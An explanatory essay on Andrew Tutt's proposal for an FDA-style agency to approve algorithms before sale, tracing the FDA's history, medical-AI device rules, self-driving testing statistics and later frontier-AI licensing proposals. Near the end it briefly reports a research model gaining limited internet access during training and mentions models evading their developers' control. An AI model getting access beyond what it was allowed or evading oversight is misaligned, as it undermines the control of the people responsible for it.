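# Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" and premarket approval of AI

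## What did Andrew Tutt propose, and why?

In "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a United States federal agency that would decide whether companies may sell certain kinds of software. He modeled it on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the United States. Most software would face no federal scrutiny. But before selling a complex and dangerous algorithm, a developer would have to show the agency that the algorithm was safe and effective for its intended use and that there were satisfactory measures against harmful misuse.

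Tutt wrote the paper in a personal capacity while working as an attorney-adviser in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The first draft of *An FDA for Algorithms* was posted in March 2016 on the Social Science Research Network, a repository for working papers. In its abstract, Tutt proposed an agency with three powers: to sort algorithms into regulatory categories, to keep them off the market until trials have proved them safe and effective, and to impose disclosure rules and limits on use. All three remain in the published article. Both versions predate the chatbots of the 2020s. Tutt had in mind self-driving cars, surgical assistants, trading programs, hiring software and systems for running the power grid.

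### What the FDA does before a drug goes on sale

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must apply to the FDA, which has 30 days to object. Human trials then run in three phases, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018). Phase I uses a small number of volunteers to find the right dose and the acute side effects. Phases II and III use larger groups of people with the disease to test whether the drug works and check further for harm. The company sends all the results to the FDA, whose reviewers decide whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. They also check the label and the factory. The FDA normally wants at least two well-controlled Phase III trials, and a standard review takes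 about ten months.

Under premarket approval, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and given permission. For a drug, the permission covers an intended use, the stated purpose for which the company tested it. Any other use is off-label, and the FDA forbids manufacturers from promoting a drug for off-label uses.

Most products are sold in America without premarket approval. A ladder maker needs no federal permission to sell a new ladder, but a customer who is injured when a rung snaps can sue. Lawyers call rules that apply before release *ex ante* regulation, and rules or lawsuits that apply after harm has occurred *ex post*. The *ex post* approach doesn't delay harmless products, and the fear of a lawsuit gives firms a reason to be careful in advance. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of the lawsuits over the arthritis drug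 Vioxx, which nearly sank its maker, Merck. So Tutt needed a reason to think that lawsuits would work unusually badly for algorithms.

### Why lawsuits would struggle with algorithms that learn

An algorithm is a set of instructions that a computer can carry out. With most algorithms, a programmer who finds an error can trace it to the instructions and correct it. Tutt was concerned with machine learning, in which programmers build a system that works out its own method from examples or practice.

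IBM's Deep Blue, for example, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, judged positions with more than 8,000 features, most of which its engineers had chosen and weighted by hand. Giraffe, a program from 2015, learned to judge positions by playing against itself for 72 hours, and its developer reported that it did so about as well as the best expert-designed programs. Because no engineer wrote Giraffe's method down, engineers can't simply look it up. Tutt wanted regulators to measure such systems' predictability (how hard it is to know the output in advance) and explainability (how hard it is to account for the output afterwards). Black-box algorithms are hard to predict and explain, even for the people who made them.

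Tutt's first example is IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011. In the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about a city whose two largest airports have names from the Second World War. Both champions gave the correct answer, Chicago. IBM's engineers could think of several explanations for the error but did not really know which was right. Watson had learned that category titles are only a weak guide to the answer, some American towns are called Toronto, the Canadian Toronto has a team in baseball's American League, and Watson may have failed to connect Chicago's airports with the war.

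The other case was a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, failed to brake as a tractor-trailer turned left in front of it. When Tutt wrote, the possible explanations were that the car's sensors missed the trailer, that the software could not tell the trailer's white side from a bright sky, that the software mistook the trailer for an overhead sign, or that the car recognised the danger too late to stop.

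Neither case is strong evidence by itself. Watson had assigned very low confidence to its answer, which pleased its engineers, and a system that can indicate when it is guessing is less opaque than the anecdote suggests. In the Tesla case, Tutt concedes that it is unclear whether the algorithms failed. If the radar and camera missed a truck, that is an equipment failure of a kind courts have long handled. The two cases do support a narrower point, that after a learning system fails, its makers may have a list of plausible causes and no good way to choose between them.

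That matters because a person suing for negligence must show, roughly, that the defendant fell below a standard of reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Tutt thinks both can be difficult to prove.

- Responsibility is hard to measure. We have a workable idea of a negligent driver but none of a negligent algorithm, and a self-driving car that causes a small collision to avoid a large one may be working exactly as designed.
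- It is also hard to trace. If hiring software turns down too many applicants of one race, the cause might be a bug, a typing error, skewed training data, discrimination in the wider society that the data reflect, or chance.
- And it is hard to assign to a person. One company may give away code that strangers modify and reuse, while another sells only training data and a third sells trading advice that a human must confirm.

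Tutt argues that three qualities, in combination, call for an agency with the power of premarket review. The most worrying algorithms are complex, so buyers cannot judge their risks as they can with a ladder. They are also opaque, so people may take years to trace a small, accumulating harm or a rare, grave one to its cause, and lawsuits and bad publicity then correct the product too slowly. And some are dangerous enough that it would be unwise to wait for a disaster before acting. Tutt adapted this test from Eric Posner and Glen Weyl, whose 2013 article *An FDA for Financial Innovation* used much the same criteria to argue for a safety agency for financial products.

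Tutt's argument is stronger on civil lawsuits than on criminal law, which he says will also be "no match" for the problem but barely discusses separately. His case against lawsuits is strongest where harm is diffuse or hard to notice, as with the hiring software. The harm from a car crash is concentrated and obvious, and the difficulty is explaining what happened. A rule that made the manufacturer pay whatever the explanation would avoid much of that difficulty. Tutt expects the agency to work out standards for dividing liability among coders, distributors and users, but he does not ask whether better liability rules alone might be enough.

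### Why one federal agency

Tutt also considers leaving the job to the states or to existing federal agencies, which a reader might prefer even after accepting all this.

The best argument for state regulation is that state courts adapted old accident rules, imperfectly but effectively, to the car, a machine that transformed the country. States can also try different rules and copy whatever works. Federal agencies, meanwhile, have well-known faults. Tutt takes a list of them from Stephen Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993): agencies pursue a narrow mission without regard to side effects, chase whatever issue is politically prominent, and treat similar risks differently.

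Tutt replies that Breyer's own remedy for these problems was more expertise and more insulation from politics, which a well-designed federal agency can have. State judges are generalists and move slowly. State legislatures are at least as open as a federal agency to regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. Above all, software crosses state lines. Fifty safety standards would burden developers, who would probably prefer to meet one and might also welcome a federal law that shielded them from local rules and lawsuits.

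The case for existing agencies is stronger than Tutt allows. An algorithm is usually a component of something else, and the people who understand cars, aircraft or medicine already work for the agencies that regulate them. Tutt's own footnotes contain an example of how an existing agency could approve algorithms before they reach the market. In September 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued guidance on self-driving cars, and according to press reports it was considering asking Congress for the power to approve the technology before it reached the road. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* (2017), by the law professor Nicholson Price, proposes that the existing FDA require developers of medical algorithms to disclose the information behind them, so that hospitals and insurers can evaluate the products alongside the regulator.

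Tutt objects that the same learning algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an aircraft, and two agencies might then regulate it differently. Lessons from one field would not reach the other. He also doubts that the car regulator could acquire the necessary expertise. Tutt also draws on *Making Credit Safer* (2008), in which Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren argued for what became the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. They found that the bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little interest in doing so, while the Federal Trade Commission had the interest but lacked the authority, and the result was inaction. Tutt expects the same result if each safety agency is responsible for only a small share of algorithms.

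It is not entirely clear how much power the new agency would take from existing ones. In one passage, Tutt says it would be valuable even if other agencies kept primary jurisdiction over particular technologies, which would make it a pool of expertise that the car regulator, for example, could consult. In another, he says it must have ultimate authority over algorithmic safety in every product. It could then overrule the car regulator about cars, and most of the objections about duplication would apply. Tutt accepts that concentrating so much authority invites regulatory capture, but thinks dividing it would more likely lead to incoherence. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, later warned that a certification regime might turn into box-ticking and distract from the enforcement powers that agencies already have.

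Tutt also drew on Ryan Calo, who proposed a Federal Robotics Commission in 2014. Like Tutt, Calo wanted a single expert body, and he complained that officials working on drones and those working on driverless cars were not learning from each other. Tutt proposed regulating algorithms instead of robots, arguing that the new problems come from how software learns, whether or not it is part of a robot.

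### The objections, and the history of the FDA

Tutt anticipates three objections and briefly answers each. The first is that it is too soon to regulate algorithms. Tutt replies that they improve so fast that "too soon" will become "too late" with hardly any time in between. The second is that algorithms do not need an agency, and Tutt replies that agencies exist to deal with opaque, complex and occasionally dangerous products. The third is that regulation is harmful in principle. Tutt replies that some regulation is inevitable, so the choice is between a piecemeal, reactive kind and a comprehensive one that looks ahead. This last reply is the weakest, because someone can agree that regulation is coming and still believe that premarket approval is the most expensive form of it.

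Tutt puts little weight on these replies, though, and argues from history instead. The FDA's opponents made similar arguments for a century, but disasters repeatedly led to regulation despite their objections.

Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act in 1906, when adulterated and mislabelled food and medicine were widely sold. The Act set rules for purity and labelling but did not require companies to show that their drugs were safe. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that worked against infections, so its chief chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poison. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, as Carol Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), and then sent 633 shipments around the country. More than 100 people died. Tutt says that most of them were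 children, but Jef Akst, in *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, counts 71 adults and 34 children.

Selling an untested poison as medicine was not illegal. The FDA could seize the stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. Ballentine notes that if the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to recover the drug. The case is a strong example of how *ex post* law can apply too late and provide inadequate powers.

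The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938 and required manufacturers to prove safety before sale. Tutt presents this as the response to the deaths, which is true but incomplete. According to the FDA's history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*, the bill had already been stalled in Congress for five years, and the disaster strengthened its drug provisions and got it passed. The Act did not yet fully require the FDA's permission, since a company could sell its drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

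Thalidomide came next. Abroad, this sedative caused thousands of babies to be born with missing or shortened limbs. The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States in 1960, but Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer on the case, refused to approve it because the safety data were inadequate. Merrell had meanwhile sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), and the agency links 17 American births with defects to it. (Tutt writes that Merrell began to "sell" the drug for nausea in pregnancy, but the law of the time treated this distribution as experimental, and thalidomide had not been approved for sale.) In 1962 Congress unanimously passed amendments that required companies to prove effectiveness as well as safety, in well-controlled studies on people who had given informed consent.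 The amendments also ended the 60-day default, so a drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval. Again, Congress already had a bill to work from. Senator Estes Kefauver had begun it as an attack on drug prices and misleading advertising, and he added the FDA's safety provisions after the scandal.

Tutt concludes that algorithms, if left alone, may well go through the same cycle of crisis and response, and that it would be better to create the agency before people die than after. His political prediction is reasonable. Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin, in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), call it a commonplace among scholars that new regulatory laws follow tragedies. But how an agency got a power doesn't show whether the power does more good than harm, and one of the two disasters supports Tutt on that question better than the other.

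The sulfanilamide case is very good evidence for safety testing. A few simple animal experiments would have revealed the poison, and the 1938 Act made companies do such tests. Thalidomide is weaker evidence for the 1962 law, because Kelsey held the drug back with powers the FDA had possessed since 1938. The most important thing Congress added in 1962 was a requirement to prove effectiveness, which would not have kept out thalidomide, an effective sedative. The Cato Institute emphasizes this point and cites the economist Sam Peltzman, who found in 1973 that approvals of new chemical entities after 1962 ran 61% below the number he would otherwise have expected. He concluded that the law had not simply weeded out the bad drugs. Cato is a committed opponent of this kind of regulation, and a count of missing drugs does not by itself show how many patients they would have helped or hurt. Still,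 anyone defending the 1962 law has to weigh this drop in new drugs against its benefits. Tutt does not mention the drop, though he wants algorithms to be both safe *and* effective before sale.

One of Tutt's main sources for the FDA's history is a 2010 report by the historian Ronald Hamowy, which Tutt describes as an account of the agency's successful responses to crises. The Independent Institute (2010), which published the report, summarised it as showing that crises gave the FDA political leverage to gather power while it repeatedly failed to protect the public. Hamowy and Tutt describe much the same events but draw opposite conclusions, so the events alone are not enough to show which of them is right. They also cannot establish that a procedure designed for drugs would work on software. For that, Tutt relies on an analogy between drugs and algorithms. Doctors often cannot say how a drug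 works or predict its side effects, and he expects engineers to be in the same position with the most important algorithms.

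## How would an agency test an algorithm before it is sold?

The agency would first have to work out which algorithms to leave alone. Tutt sketched a five-step scale for this.

| Type | Nickname | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | White Box | Entirely deterministic, a fixed set of instructions |
| 1 | Grey Box | Not deterministic, but easy to predict and explain |
| 2 | Black Box | Has emergent properties that make it difficult or impossible to predict or explain |
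| 3 | Sentient | Can pass a Turing test, which Tutt equates with reaching or exceeding human intelligence |
| 4 | Singularity | Can improve itself recursively, by producing learning algorithms better than itself |

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, belong at least in Type 2, since nobody can predict everything such a model will write or fully explain it afterwards. Many would also reach Type 3 because they can now pass a Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test measures imitation, so passing it is no evidence that a program is sentient, despite Type 3's nickname.

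Type 4 is harder to judge. Tutt wrote that futurists feared algorithms would be able to improve themselves in twenty to forty years, but he thought this was "probably a long way off". By 2026, AI was writing much of the code at the leading laboratories, which gave different accounts of how much this sped up work on the next model. Whether this counts as Type 4 depends on how much of the work people may still do, and Tutt's scale sets no limit.

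A bigger problem is that the scale ranks algorithms by opacity and intelligence, not harm. A chatbot that helps shoppers return shoes could be Type 3, while the software that steers a lorry is Type 2 and a simple program that opens a dam's floodgates is Type 0. Tutt says elsewhere that the categories should reflect potential for harm, both in ordinary use and through misuse, but his table has no column for it. He also confuses determinism with transparency at the bottom of the scale. A trained image classifier can be deterministic, always giving the same picture the same label, and still be a black box.

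### Standards and disclosure

The agency would decide how well the algorithms it regulated must perform. Tutt gives three sample standards, for self-driving cars, hiring software and trading programs.

The hiring standard is probably the easiest to apply. It requires 95% confidence that the applicants the software favors do not underrepresent any protected class by more than 20%. The standard adapts the "four-fifths" rule in federal employment guidelines, under which a test that passes half of the men who take it should pass at least 40% of the women. A developer could run the software on thousands of old applications before any employer bought it.

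Under the trading standard, the developer must predict from historical data, with 95% confidence, how much the program's returns will vary, and must report the figure to investors. This is in effect a labelling rule, since a very risky program would pass as long as its developer described the risk accurately.

Tutt also wanted design standards that would set satisfactory levels of predictability and explainability. He hoped that programmers could study a black-box algorithm, find the hidden features that made it effective, and build a more transparent program that performed as well. He gave no numbers and called the problem "knotty".

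Disclosure rules would be a gentler tool. Tutt follows the law professor Frank Pasquale in varying them by depth, audience and delay. A company might give a few outside experts a cursory look years later, or give the public full details at once. At the light end, an outside organisation would certify the code or training data without revealing trade secrets. A middle option, similar to the filings companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, would have the developer explain in general terms how the algorithm works, how effective it is and which errors are most likely. At the heavy end, the agency could order the release of technical details and override state trade-secret law. Tutt does not choose between these options, and he cites in a footnote Posner and Weyl's view that disclosure is a "notoriously weak" form of regulation.

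### Approval, conditions and penalties

Tutt says surprisingly little about premarket approval, the most aggressive power on the list. He says the agency could help a company design studies to prove its algorithm safe, but not what would correspond to the three phases of a drug trial or how long a review should take.

The agency could also grant conditional approval, which limits a product to certain uses or settings. Tutt gives the example of a cruise-control algorithm approved only for motorways. Using an algorithm outside those limits, or marketing one without approval, could bring legal sanctions.

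Tutt's proposal is stricter than American drug law in one respect. Doctors may lawfully prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, but Tutt would allow penalties for off-label use of an algorithm. He leaves open whether they would fall on the driver who switches on the motorway system in town or on the company whose software allowed it. Software has one advantage over pills here, because a manufacturer can program the car so that the system engages only on motorways.

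### How many miles would a self-driving car need?

Tutt's standard for self-driving cars is the most precise of the three. It requires 95% confidence that the algorithm will be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents and fewer than 80 injuries per 100 million miles. He based both limits on the risks of American driving in 2012.

Suppose a car has fatal accidents at random, at an average rate of *r* per mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles without one is e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the limit, the agency needs the car to drive far enough without a fatal accident that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the limit. It is about 265 million miles for deaths and about 3.7 million for injuries.

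A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take nine months to cover the distance needed for injuries and 53 years to cover the distance needed for fatalities.

That requirement assumes the cars have no fatal accidents. One fatal accident raises it to about 420 million miles, and two raise it to about 557 million. Safe cars will often have at least one, if only because other people drive into them. A car with half the permitted rate of fatal accidents would still have a 78% chance of at least one in its first 265 million miles.

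Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The Texas injury lawyer Angel Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, lists two fatal crashes involving its cars in that period. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025. The other was in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, when a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that had slowed to turn, and another vehicle then hit the rider. A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026, when, according to a preliminary police account, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo's lane. Reyes stresses that nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths.

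Tutt's standard counts every fatal accident that the algorithm is "involved in", whatever the cause. Ordinary crash statistics also include careful drivers hit by someone else, which makes this less unfair. Waymo had been in two fatal crashes and had driven about half the distance it would need, given that number, to show that it meets the standard. Its observed rate, 0.74 per 100 million miles, is well below the limit, but a fleet exactly at the limit would have two or fewer fatal crashes over the same distance about 41% of the time. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

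The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data and has put its methods through peer review. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2026) reports a separate study of four cities that found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would typically report to the police.

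Even so, Waymo might not pass Tutt's injury test. It has 67 injury-causing crashes per 100 million miles, but Tutt's limit is 80 injuries over the same distance, so Waymo would fail if many of those crashes hurt two or more people. The human drivers in the comparison, with 377 crashes, would fail badly. This is partly because Tutt took his limit from driving across the whole country, while Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and adds an allowance for unreported injury crashes. An agency that used the national figure in a rule would hold taxis in San Francisco to a standard that the city's own drivers come nowhere near meeting. It would need to choose its benchmark at least as carefully as its confidence level.

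The more basic difficulty is that Waymo built most of this record by carrying passengers, which premarket approval would have forbidden until the record existed. A regulator can measure common harms in a trial but rare ones only after wide use, and some harms from general-purpose models have no measurable rate.

The agency could partly get around this problem in several ways. It could give conditional approval to a small service in one city and let it grow as the evidence came in. It could also use less severe harms to estimate the effect on deaths. Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse, but the agency would have to assume that deaths would fall in proportion. Or it could accept simulations, though somebody would have to check the simulator. When Waymo simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it replaced the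 driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Software updates also complicate testing. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions, and it evaluates each new release separately before putting it on the road. Pooling is sensible for measuring the effect of the whole service, but an approval agency would be judging a particular version. No version would ever qualify if every update reset the mileage to zero, but if the old miles always counted, a company could earn approval with one system and then replace it with another. Tutt does not discuss updates to approved algorithms, although a system that keeps learning may change every week.

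### What the FDA does with medical AI

The FDA has had to deal with this in practice, because it regulates medical software, such as programs that look for tumors in scans. It starts with risk, which Tutt's scale leaves out. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that the agency sorts devices from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk), which includes devices that support human life.

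Most devices that need a review reach the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no predicate, and can use the De Novo route instead. High-risk devices normally need full premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to supply its own evidence of safety and effectiveness. (The FDA keeps the name "premarket approval" for this last route, but all three involve a review before sale.)

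The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, according to a tally by the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 (2.5%) through De Novo and 21 (1.3%) through full premarket approval. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive, but the proportions are probably about right. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a separate study in which 1,376 of 1,430 devices through 2025, also 96.2%, were cleared by 510(k).

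A regulator can review large numbers of algorithms before sale, but it rarely does so in the way Tutt had in mind. Asking for proof of similarity is reasonable for the tenth program that takes the same measurement from the same type of scan, but small differences add up. Ong and colleagues describe "predicate creep", in which each device resembles the last but the newest differs greatly from the one the agency originally examined in depth. The FDA has even cleared some AI devices by comparing them with earlier devices that used no machine learning.

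The clinical evidence for some AI devices is thin. RAPS (2025), a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reported on a study by Siontis and colleagues of all 903 AI devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. For almost a quarter of them, the manufacturers stated that they had done no clinical performance study. IntuitionLabs describes another audit, of 691 devices, which found gaps in the reporting of study design, sample size, patient outcomes and safety assessments. A hospital deciding whether to buy one of these devices would therefore often have little clinical evidence to use. Neither finding means that the devices don't work, and a program that only measures the size of an organ may not need a trial on patients.

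The FDA has a way of handling updates that Tutt's proposal lacks. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, and IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of new AI clearances in 2025 included one. The plans partly address the objection in *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* that approval based on clinical trials suits unchanging products and would slow down algorithms that improve with new data. Price wanted moderate premarket requirements for high-risk algorithms, simple registration for lower-risk ones, and close monitoring of both after sale. A change plan covers only changes the manufacturer foresaw, so it suits retraining on more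 scans better than switching to a new kind of model.

Generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, is the hardest kind to test. By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that used it, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Model size does not seem to be the obstacle. IntuitionLabs notes that in 2026 Aidoc won clearance for a triage product built on a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks. Triage is a narrow task that a regulator can define and test.

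A language model that answers any question has no such boundary, and Ong and colleagues explain why device rules fit it badly. The rules depend on the intended use, which is hard to state for a general tool. Human experts have to assess the long answers, which makes continuous monitoring expensive. A developer may build a medical product on another company's model, and nobody can predict how changes to that model will affect the product. Regulators also have no good way to track off-label use.

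Regulators also disagree about what counts as a medical device. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the clinical note. Ong and colleagues judge that a scribe is not a medical device under American rules, probably is one in Britain and possibly is one in the European Union. In any of these places, an invented symptom in the note could mislead the next doctor. Companies already sell scribes without approval as devices. A general chatbot is even further from the FDA's process, because its maker can decline to claim any medical purpose even though millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

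## How did the idea become proposals to license frontier AI?

General-purpose chatbots fit the FDA's device rules badly, but they also made an FDA for AI a popular idea. Tutt had written about software with a particular job, such as driving or hiring. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, politicians and researchers began to discuss licensing, meaning any rule that requires government permission for an activity such as training or releasing a model. They mostly had in mind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

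Some of the later work cites Tutt directly, including a 2024 report by the AI Now Institute and papers from 2024 by Daniel Carpenter, one of them written with Carson Ezell. Carpenter and Ezell write about "approval regulation", their term for required testing combined with a regulator's power to veto the next step based on the results.

Elsewhere, a resemblance to Tutt's proposal is poor evidence of his influence, because anyone looking for an American regulator with a veto over new products will think of the FDA. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop remark that applying the FDA's lessons to AI is not a new idea, and they cite a Federalist Society post on the problem with an "FDA for Algorithms". So they knew Tutt's phrase, at least through a critic, but they based their design on the FDA's rules for medical devices and on interviews with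 20 experts. They also found 43 submissions to a federal consultation on AI accountability that mentioned the FDA as an inspiration.

### The Senate in 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and have the power to revoke those licenses. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked for a safety review like the FDA's before "widespread deployment". In September Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models.

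None of this became law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 relied on reporting requirements instead, and Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) notes that no model trained by then had used enough computation to trigger them. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Blumenthal and Hawley tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar companies from deploying the most advanced systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing program. Congress has still not given any agency the power to license models.

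### Safe before sale

Stein and Dunlop base their design on how the FDA regulates the riskiest medical software. It relies on approval gates, points in development that a product cannot pass until the regulator has accepted the evidence. They argue that a gate works best after a risk has become identifiable but before it can spread. With a drug or device, the harm starts when the company distributes the product, so the regulator knows where to put the gate. That is harder to decide for a foundation model. If criminals use a chatbot to write code for a phishing scam, the risk may have begun in training, when the model learned to program, or at release. It may then have spread through a leak, the chatbot or another company's product.

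They therefore propose two reviews. A regulator would have to approve the model itself before release, and for high-risk uses, such as allocating doctors' time in a hospital, the existing regulator for that field would review that use as well. Developers would also have to notify the regulator before large training runs.

At the first gate, the developer would submit documentation of the model and its training data, tests of its capabilities, a risk assessment and the results of an outside audit. It would also list the changes it planned or could foresee, much as device makers do in the FDA's change control plans. Officials would examine the important evidence themselves. Compulsory fees from AI companies would pay for much of this, as fees from drug and device companies pay for about half of the FDA's budget. Stein and Dunlop leave open whether the regulator should be a new agency.

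After release, companies would report incidents and near misses, give users an easy way to complain, and restrict or withdraw a model that proved harmful. Cloud providers and sites that host models would have to help remove it. This could work well for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but would do much less about one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

The main gap in Stein and Dunlop's proposal is that, as they accept, nobody has an established standard for a safe foundation model. They would begin with light approval requirements and strong transparency rules, then set firmer thresholds as the regulator learned. The FDA's standards developed in a similar way. But for the first few years, developers would have to prove something that neither they nor the regulator could define, and the regulator might find it hard to justify refusing anyone approval.

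### Certified Safe

Salvador borrows mainly from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. The process would have four steps.

1. A company that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computation applies for a Training Authorization. It describes the model, the timetable and how it expects the model's capabilities to develop, and the regulator verifies that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
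2. While the regulator monitors the training, the two sides draw up a Certification Basis. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the company plans experiments to demonstrate that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the company carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets out how the company may deploy it, and instructions for keeping it safe and secure afterwards.

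Computation is a convenient trigger because the company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude one, and Salvador warns that the threshold may fail to filter out safe models. A fixed threshold is also likely to miss a growing number of dangerous models, because better algorithms let developers get the same capabilities from less computation.

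Salvador supports the choice of the FAA by citing its safety record of two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, at more than ten million flights a year. The record is impressive, but because it covers only American aviation, it leaves out the 346 people who died when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, whose design the FAA had certified, crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019.

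Aircraft engineers also have a fairly complete idea of what can bring down a plane. For AI, Salvador lists as unsolved both writing a comprehensive set of requirements for deployment and finding reliable experiments to test them. The Certification Basis consists of these requirements and experiments, so the procedure is much better developed than the test it relies on.

### From the point of sale to the training run

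| | Tutt | Stein and Dunlop | Salvador |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator reviews | An algorithm for an intended use | A general model, then its high-risk uses | A general model |
| When the developer needs permission | Before sale | Before release, and again before some uses | Before training, and again before deployment |
| What the developer must show | Safety and effectiveness | Mainly safety | Safety and security |

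Both later designs largely drop the requirement to prove effectiveness, understandably, since a general model has no single intended use at which it could be shown to work. But the FDA relies on evidence of effectiveness to decide whether a drug's side effects are worth accepting. A regulator that examined only safety would have no formal way to credit a somewhat risky model for being very useful. Stein and Dunlop do want regulators to balance risks and benefits, but when they suggest something like a clinical study for particular applications, its purpose is to estimate the risks.

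Requiring approval before training matters because a model can cause problems before anyone tries to sell it. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Tutt's agency would have had no application to review, because OpenAI was not yet offering the model to anyone. Under Stein and Dunlop's design, the regulator would have known about a large training run but would not have had to authorize it. Salvador's regulator could have required the model to be isolated from the internet as a condition of the Training Authorization.

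That would have helped only if someone had checked that the isolation worked. The first implementation challenge Salvador lists is unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, which is hard for outsiders to see. After the incident, OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training. It also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These reviews resemble those in the licensing proposals, but OpenAI decides whether its own models pass.

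### The White House takes up the comparison

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and gave only a small group of partners access. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an executive order on such models. Companies would release the models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Bloomberg Law reported in *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

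The draft order was much weaker than that. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes a leaked version that would have given the government access to models for 90 days before launch, but only if the developer volunteered. A clause ruled out mandatory licensing. On May 21 Trump called off the signing at short notice, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. According to press reports that Görgen cites, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had each just spoken to the president. Sacks worried that voluntary reviews might one day become compulsory.

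Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It cut the access period to a maximum of 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones the framework covers. Under Section 3(c), the order does not authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The government could examine a model if the developer agreed, but the order gave it no power to refuse permission.

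*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the clause ruled out an FDA for AI, while the classified tests gave the government a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. The tests do this for hacking, but they would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it would evade its developer's control.

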